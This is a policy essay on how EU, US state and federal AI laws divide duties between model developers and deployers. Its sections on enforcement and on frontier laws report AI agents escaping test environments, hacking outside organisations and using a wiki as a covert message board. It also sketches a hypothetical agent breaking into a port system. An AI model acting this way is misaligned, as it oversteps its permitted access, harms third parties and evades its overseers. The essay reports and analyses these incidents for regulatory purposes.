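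A much lower threshold would bring in thousands of small companies, most of which make harmless changes. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung expect that lawmakers will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They think direct duties on modifiers may be justified where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Restrictions on changes work when customers use a model through the developer's servers, but are hard to enforce once anyone can download it. The Commission treats the one-third rule as an indication and judges each case on its facts.

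### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a developer could read "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" in many ways. The Act therefore provides for a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show the Commission that they comply, and other developers must do so by other means.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code from autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which annoyed campaign groups. This made practical sense because the developers knew best how to test their models, but the workshops also gave the companies with duties under the code a better chance to influence its wording.

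Benifei and other negotiators of the Act thought the drafts of the code were becoming too weak. In March 2025, their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025) urged the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy against systemic risks. The final code, published that July, requires developers to analyse four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide whether these are systemic. Discrimination in hiring therefore remains mostly a matter for companies that use the models, like the firm in Lyon.

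Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code of practice. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It argued that the code went beyond the Act. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act still apply to Meta.

Also in July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was unwilling to grant a general delay at that stage. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

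### Delay for the users, enforcement for the developers

Four months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules after all, in the same Digital Omnibus package as the browser signal for consent. The European Parliament announced its approval on 16 June 2026 in *AI Act* (2026), and governments approved the delay by the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems such as the hiring tool now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices has until August 2028.

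The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* had supported a delay, arguing that large model developers could absorb the cost of legal uncertainty but small companies could not. Only eight member states had clearly designated the authorities meant to advise companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real because the EU delayed the requirements for high-risk systems without reducing what she considers excessive demands.

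The model duties kept their original timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

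In 2022 the developers wanted the law to regulate uses of models, not the models themselves. For the hiring tool, the EU is temporarily doing the reverse. The Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to the Lyon firm or the supermarket chain, although data protection and anti-discrimination laws do. Of the three companies, only the developer, which knows the least about hiring, already has significant duties under the Act.

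The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for firms that build on a model to report its developer. The Lyon firm could use it if the developer's documentation was missing or useless, though it might hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

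It is not clear how much the office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

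By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In 2023, Microsoft had asked for foundation models not placed on the market to be exempt. The exclusion makes sense for a student's experiment, but much less sense for a powerful model that can reach other people's computers.

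### What the lobbying changed

The papers show exactly what the firms asked for, so it is possible to compare their requests with the result.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave general-purpose AI out of the Act | Microsoft and BSA, 2022 | Refused |
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Google and OpenAI, 2022 | Granted |
| Regulate only the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Partly granted: all have some duties, the most capable have more |
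| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Mostly refused: developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Remove the duty to report environmental impact | Google and Meta, 2023 | Mostly granted: developers document energy use for regulators |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Granted in the Act, but the Code usually expects outside evaluators |
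| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft, 2023 | Largely granted |

A granted request is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because officials may have agreed with the argument. Several governments opposed duties on general-purpose AI in May 2022, before Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had sent most of these papers. Companies could have lobbied those governments earlier without a public record, however. The firms' main point about unknown uses was also sound, so legislators might have declined to make developers test a language model against the rules for hiring even without lobbying.

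The detailed requests provide better evidence. OpenAI argued that AI that merely drafts job advertisements or exam questions should not count as high-risk. Lawmakers then added an exemption that closely matched what OpenAI wanted, according to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, whom Perrigo consulted. Few voters would have asked for such an exemption. The firms seem to have had the most success in shaping definitions and exemptions, and the least in avoiding duties altogether.

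ChatGPT probably did more than any campaign group to settle whether model providers or the companies that use their models would bear the duties. The delay of December 2022 looked like a victory for the developers, but it meant that negotiators decided the question a year later, when far more people understood what these models could do. Corporate Europe Observatory had thought the final negotiations highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. Its documents are reliable evidence of what companies wanted, but the group tended to overestimate how much they would get.

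The companies that came closest to removing the duties were much smaller than Google. Mistral had about 18 employees in 2023, but the French government wanted it to succeed, and France had a vote in the Council. Even so, Mistral got only lighter duties for its smaller open models, and no exemption for any model that reaches the top tier.

Developers avoided the specific duty they had fought in 2022, which was to make a general-purpose system meet requirements written for uses such as hiring. From the first draft to the final law, most of that work stayed with companies like the Lyon firm. By the final law, the firm had gained a right to documentation from its supplier and a regulator to complain to if the supplier doesn't provide it.

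## American frontier AI laws: regulating models or regulating uses

In Brussels, Google and Microsoft argued that the law should govern what people do with an AI model and leave most of the compliance work to the companies that build on it. A similar argument helped defeat California's SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to put safety duties on model developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones.

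### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener aimed the bill at a handful of companies. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered a model if training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. A company that fine-tuned such a model itself counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

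The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

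A developer would have had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, including after someone modified it, and add safeguards.
3. Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

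The bill also gave duties to operators of large computing clusters.

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the first penalty could have been up to $20 million. That is small beside a harm of $500 million, but the attorney general could also have sought damages. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to customers, so a developer couldn't have used its terms of service to pass it to a firm like the tutoring company.

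### What the companies and professors wrote

Meta told Wiener that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that start-ups depend on and hold developers to standards that didn't yet exist. Google also opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, called the thresholds arbitrary and said they would burden start-ups. The firm has since urged lawmakers to regulate the use of AI rather than its development.

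In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued instead that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models, while states could legislate on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. This would leave models to Congress and uses to the states. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the models would have had no binding safety rules for the time being. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In 2023 OpenAI had publicly advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

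Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to penalise developers after a harm instead of enforcing precautions beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee them. Wiener made many of the changes. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company wasn't certain of this.

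Academics were divided over the bill. Andrew Ng of Stanford compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict and harm open research. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation.

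In his veto message, Newsom objected, as Ng had, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for an important decision, and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which is a reason to cover more models. But he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quoted that passage when it considered Wiener's next bill.

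### The case for regulating only uses

The opponents' argument makes three claims:

- A model harms nobody until someone uses it.
- Its developer can't foresee what that person will do.
- Duties on the model therefore burden harmless uses, and discourage developers from publishing models for others to build on.

All three hold for a hiring tool that gives mothers lower scores, as the European negotiations showed, but they are much weaker for the harms SB 1047 targeted.

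A model can do damage that no customer asked for. Besides the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. When a model breaks into a company during its developer's tests, a law on uses has no deployer to bind. None of these incidents caused close to $500 million in damage, so they wouldn't have counted as critical harms under SB 1047, but the bill's testing and reporting duties were meant to catch such behaviour before it caused that much damage.

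Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help him culture a dangerous virus. He already faces a long prison sentence if he succeeds, so another law on his use of AI would add little. The company that made the app could filter his questions, but a small firm is unlikely to employ anyone who can tell a dangerous virology question from a student's. The model's developer can hire such people once and build the refusal into every product that uses the model.

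The law rarely requires developers to predict every use of a model, which they can't do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They apply this reasoning to organisations that deploy AI agents, and argue that published incidents have already put those organisations on notice. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to developers, who run the tests and see the incidents first. SB 1047 named the kinds of harm it covered, and excluded cases where the model only repeated publicly accessible information or did not materially contribute to what other software did.

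The burden on harmless uses would probably have been modest. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that they affected only models costing over $100 million to train. A developer would have tested each model once rather than for every use. Stricter safeguards do, however, hinder vaccine researchers when the model refuses their legitimate questions.

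Meta's objection about open models is the strongest. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, so publishing a model would have remained legal. But the developer also had to consider what others might do to the model, and anyone can cheaply strip the safety training from a downloaded model. A careful lawyer might have advised Meta not to publish its most capable models, which would have been a real loss to the companies and universities that use them. That doesn't mean the duty belonged further down the chain, because nobody there can recall a published model either, and the developer's decision to release it is the last point at which anyone can prevent misuse.

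### What survived in California and New York

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but largely lets them decide what precautions to take.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million |
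| Safety plan | Must amount to reasonable care | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

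SB 53 still applies to models and uses the same computing threshold as an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed partly because it focused on large models. He seems to have objected less to the threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, according to the California State Assembly. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally and instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. These last two changes, which looked technical in 2025, became more important a year later, when several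 of the most alarming incidents involved models that companies were testing internally.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards agreement with federal rules. The largest developers already published safety plans, so the law changed little for them and required their competitors to publish plans too. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, still objected that California was regulating how companies develop AI.

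New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

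OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version of the bill. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would spend money against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

### Publish a plan, escape the lawsuit

Some bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish a safety plan. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for a critical harm if it had published its safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed the bill, saying the bill focused on reducing serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law shouldn't excuse companies from liability.

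The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. If a careless developer's model helped someone kill 99 people, and nobody else was seriously hurt, the victims' families could sue the developer, but they couldn't if 100 people died. They could still sue the company that deployed the model, but hardly any deployer could pay for a disaster of that size, so the victims would bear most of the loss.

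Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, shifts liability more openly. It would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their product for a client, provided the developers publish certain technical information about it. A patient harmed by a wrong AI diagnosis would then have to sue the doctor. This has some logic because the doctor can check the diagnosis, but she can't retrain the model to prevent the same error with other patients.

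Other groups want to put liability on model developers instead. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, drafted a model state law that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that the model had "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The institute's second draft treats the developer as the manufacturer of a product, unless a third party has substantially altered the model, and lets victims recover damages from any responsible firm in the supply chain. LawAI, a legal think tank, argued for strict liability during the debate over SB 1047. It argued that a developer that can avoid liability by following its own plan will focus on what the attorney general can prove rather than on safety.

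OpenAI's position on liability has become less clear. A few months after backing a fairly broad safe harbour in Illinois, the company accepted liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, in its 2026 blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle, without a workable legal standard.

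### Congress moves towards regulating models

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put duties on frontier developers but not on most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from regulating model development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

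The two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) notes that the Act would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, states would have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The bill therefore divided regulation between the federal government and the states much as OpenAI had asked two years earlier.

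The June draft relied on private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department and on penalties of $1 million per violation. NetChoice complained that audits could expose trade secrets, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a market for them.

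Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The word "imminent" supports his reading, because a model that could help make a weapon may pose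 no imminent risk until somebody tries to make one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

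| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Developers need approval before release | Yes |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

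The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft its sponsors released on 2 December, departs furthest from regulating only uses. The government would test models before developers used them internally, which would cover the stage when several of the 2026 break-ins happened. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a furniture company tells an AI agent to cut its shipping costs, and the agent breaks into a port's booking system to move the company's containers up the queue. To win an ordinary negligence case, the port would have to show that someone was careless. The furniture company would argue that its instruction was lawful, and the developer would argue that it couldn't have known what this customer would ask for. Under the Act, the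 port could hold the developer liable even though nobody intended the break-in.

This rule gives the duty to the firm that can correct the behaviour for every customer at once. It could also make the furniture company careless about which passwords it gives the agent, unless the developer can recover part of the cost from the company. The rule seems not to cover harm that a user intends, such as a break-in the furniture company asked for, so it would do less about deliberate misuse than SB 1047 tried to do.

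Most public comments from trade groups and developers had addressed the earlier drafts. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a call that week for standards to keep people in control of AI, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time, because the government could issue emergency orders almost at once but most other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. The sponsors will almost certainly have to begin again in the next Congress.

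## Colorado's AI Act: developers against deployers

Colorado regulated uses of AI, as opponents of California's SB 1047 wanted lawmakers to do. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered any system that helped to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a home, regardless of how powerful the model was. A law on uses still has to divide duties between the firm that makes a tool and the firm that uses it. Colorado argued over that division for two years, then repealed the act before it took effect.

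The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of such "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability, national origin or another protected characteristic. The bill also gave developers and deployers separate lists of tasks. If the attorney general sued a firm that had completed its list, the court would presume that the firm had taken reasonable care.

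### A bank buys a loan-scoring tool

Suppose a bank in Denver buys a tool that scores loan applicants. The developer trained it on two million past loans, very few of them to recent immigrants. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. A nurse who arrived from the Philippines three years ago scores 570, although she has a steady job and has never missed a payment.

The nurse knows only that she didn't get the loan. The developer knows about the gap in its training data and may have test results showing that the tool underrates recent immigrants. The bank knows why it chose 600, whom it has refused and whether its staff ever overrule the score.

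Under the 2024 act, the developer would have had to summarise the training data for the bank, disclose the tool's known limitations, describe how it had tested for discrimination, and explain how to use and monitor the tool. The bank would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the tool's impact every year, and tell the nurse in advance that it was using AI. If it refused her, it would have had to explain the main reasons, let her correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, have a person review her appeal.

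The act did less to send information from deployers back to developers. A bank that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general, but no duty to tell the developer. If the developer received a credible report, it had to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knew of. One bank's discovery could therefore have protected applicants at other banks that used the same system, but only if someone reported it to the developer.

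Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they used the tool as intended and hadn't trained it on their own data. A bank counted as compliant if its regulators already examined its use of AI under equivalent or stricter rules. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

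### The deal that collapsed over liability

Within weeks of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. A bill in the 2025 regular session would have ended the duty of reasonable care and excused some developers that publish their models' weights, according to Colorado Capitol Watch. The bill and a last-minute attempt to delay the act both failed.

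Polis called legislators back in August 2025, mainly to fix the budget, and put the AI Act on the agenda too. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's new bill, according to an Axios count quoted in *Colorado’s AI Act* (Simon, 2025). Amazon and large health care companies each hired several.

The new bill replaced the duty of care and yearly assessments with disclosure requirements. In return, it made developers and deployers jointly liable when the use of a system violated the law. LexisNexis' *Possible Changes Coming to CO AI Law & More* (2025) describes the amended bill as shifting more of the burden onto developers.

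On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal. By Monday morning the deal was failing, mainly over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had reached agreement, and blamed the large technology companies, which he said "don't like the liability." The software group BSA, which had also fought the French text in Brussels, said the proposal "fell short", as Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* reports. Rodriguez replaced the whole bill with one that delayed the 2024 act from February to June 2026.

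The division between the firms that make AI and everyone who uses it was somewhat less clear than Rodriguez's account suggests. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which represents many deployers, called the liability clause "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). Deployers had their own reason to dislike the clause, because joint liability can make a bank pay for its supplier's mistakes too. Some companies, such as Amazon, also belong to both groups because they sell AI and use it.

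### Who pays when the other firm can't

Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the firms responsible. That firm can then try to recover the other firms' shares. Colorado normally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the bill would have made an exception for AI.

Suppose discrimination costs a group of applicants $100,000, and a court finds the lender 70% at fault and the developer 30%.

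| | Each firm pays its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | Lender pays $70,000, developer $30,000 | The same, once the firms have settled up |
| Lender is bankrupt | Victims get $30,000 | Developer pays $100,000 |
| Developer is bankrupt | Victims get $70,000 | Lender pays $100,000 |

The rule matters most when one firm can't pay. A developer that sells to 500 lenders bears the risk that any of them can't pay, while a lender that buys one tool bears that risk for only one supplier. Large developers are also more likely to be sued, because lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money.

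Developers also objected that they don't deal directly with the people their tools affect. A developer can't see a nurse's payslips, for example, or tell a bank to lower its threshold. The committee version of the bill, published by the Colorado General Assembly, also went well beyond discrimination, covering any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated".

Under that version, a developer could escape joint liability by showing that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. The developer also had to show either that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse or that it had specifically forbidden it. The defence might not have applied if the deployer was merely careless, because carelessness might not count as misuse. Simon reports that Rodriguez removed the defence during the floor debate and later withdrew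 the whole liability clause, but too late to save the deal.

The case for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the loss when a firm goes bankrupt, and the victims did nothing wrong. The developer can also prepare for the risk by checking its customers' finances, charging risky ones more or requiring them to buy insurance. The nurse can do none of this, and she would find it very hard to prove how much the training data and the bank's threshold each contributed to the decision to refuse her. The drawback is that developers might refuse to sell to small lenders, which are the most likely to go bankrupt.

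### What the legislature did in 2026

Simon concluded after the special session that the AI Act had "found its footing and refuses to be moved," but the Act was gone eight months later.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. Weiser agreed that month not to enforce the act for the time being. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the court's order of 27 April as a temporary restraining order. Because the state had agreed not to enforce the act, the order is weak evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

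Polis had meanwhile set up a working group at the Chamber's suggestion, and it met mostly in private. The group's March draft became SB 26-189 with one significant change. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The two acts compare as follows for the bank and its supplier.

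| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Both firms | Neither, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| What the developer tells the bank | Training data, limitations, bias testing, instructions | Categories of training data, known limitations, instructions, important updates |
| What the developer tells the attorney general | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Nothing routinely |
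| What the bank must check | Risk programme and yearly assessment | Nothing in advance |
| What the nurse gets after a refusal | Main reasons, correction of data, an appeal | An account of the tool's role, more detail on request, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a violation | No general right | 60 days where a fix is possible, until 2030 |

Under the new bill, the developer no longer has to describe its bias testing and the bank no longer has to look for bias, so the tool could go on underrating immigrants until enough of them complained. Rodriguez sponsored the bill but told a committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). He blamed technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to state rules on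 AI. The lawsuit and a governor who had never liked the act must have helped too, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved by itself.

The legislature compromised on liability. The 2026 law confirms that victims can sue developers as well as deployers under Colorado's discrimination laws, and requires courts to divide responsibility by relative fault. It creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

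In early December 2026, neither act governs the bank's decisions. If the bank refuses the nurse this month, she must rely on older laws, such as the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and already requires banks to give reasons for a refusal. xAI's case could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

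Weiser has until then to finish the detailed rules. At an October hearing on his draft, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. Weiser's office has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding. The objection is fair, but firms have little reason to expect many lawsuits, because the legislature gave Weiser's department only $46,190 for the law's first budget year, on the assumption that it would need less than half of one extra employee.

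### What each group wanted

In August 2025, the ACLU, AARP, Consumer Reports and the state's AFL-CIO union federation supported Rodriguez's bill, and NetChoice opposed it. TechNet, CCIA, the Colorado Technology Association, the Chamber and the association of school executives asked for changes, and the bankers' association was neutral, according to the official witness lists in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025).

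Nobody testified against the new bill in May 2026. The school executives, the technology association, the hospital association and the main teachers' union now supported it, while several consumer and labour groups that had backed the 2025 bill asked for amendments (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026)). Most of the details of those requests come from The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026), a report by the Chamber's own news service.

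| Group | Position or request | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Remove the right to fix violations before facing penalties | Keeps it until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| American Innovators Network (start-ups) | Make that right permanent | Lets it expire |
| Data & Society (researchers) | Yearly audits by developers and deployers | No audits |
| Jed Brown, a computer scientist | Let individuals sue under the new law | Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties |
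| TechNet | Tell people only the categories of data behind a decision | Also requires types and sources on request, but protects trade secrets |
| Hospitals | Supported the 2026 bill | Exempts most decisions about patients from the main duties |
| Banks | Neutral in 2025 | Lets them use their federal refusal notice if it covers the same ground |
| Schools | Wanted changes in 2025, supported the 2026 bill | Lets them use existing procedures for student records |

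Hospitals, banks and schools each got a provision written for them. This is partly reasonable, because a bank that already explains its refusals under federal law shouldn't have to send a second letter repeating the explanation. Alston & Bird (2026) notes, however, that the new law has no exemption for small deployers, although most of the tasks the 2024 act excused them from are no longer required of anyone.

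### How a contract can undo the split

Whatever a statute says about fault, the developer and the bank also have a contract. Three kinds of term can change who ends up paying:

- An indemnity makes one firm cover the other's losses. If the bank has promised to cover all claims about the tool, the developer sends the bank the bill for its $30,000 share.
- A usage policy forbids certain uses, so that the supplier can blame the customer when one of them goes wrong.
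- A disclaimer or cap limits what the customer can recover from the supplier.

OpenAI's 2023 business terms contained all three. Customers had to cover claims over the applications they built, and OpenAI generally capped its own liability at what the customer had paid in the previous year. Its usage policies of October 2025 also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions, including those on credit, without human review. Suppliers sometimes accept liability to win customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend businesses sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, if they had used the built-in safeguards. Copyright risk comes largely from training data, which the supplier chose, so it was sensible for the supplier to bear the cost.

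An indemnity doesn't hurt the victims as long as somebody pays them, but it leaves the developer with little financial reason to fix a fault that only the developer can fix. A small lender has no power to negotiate.

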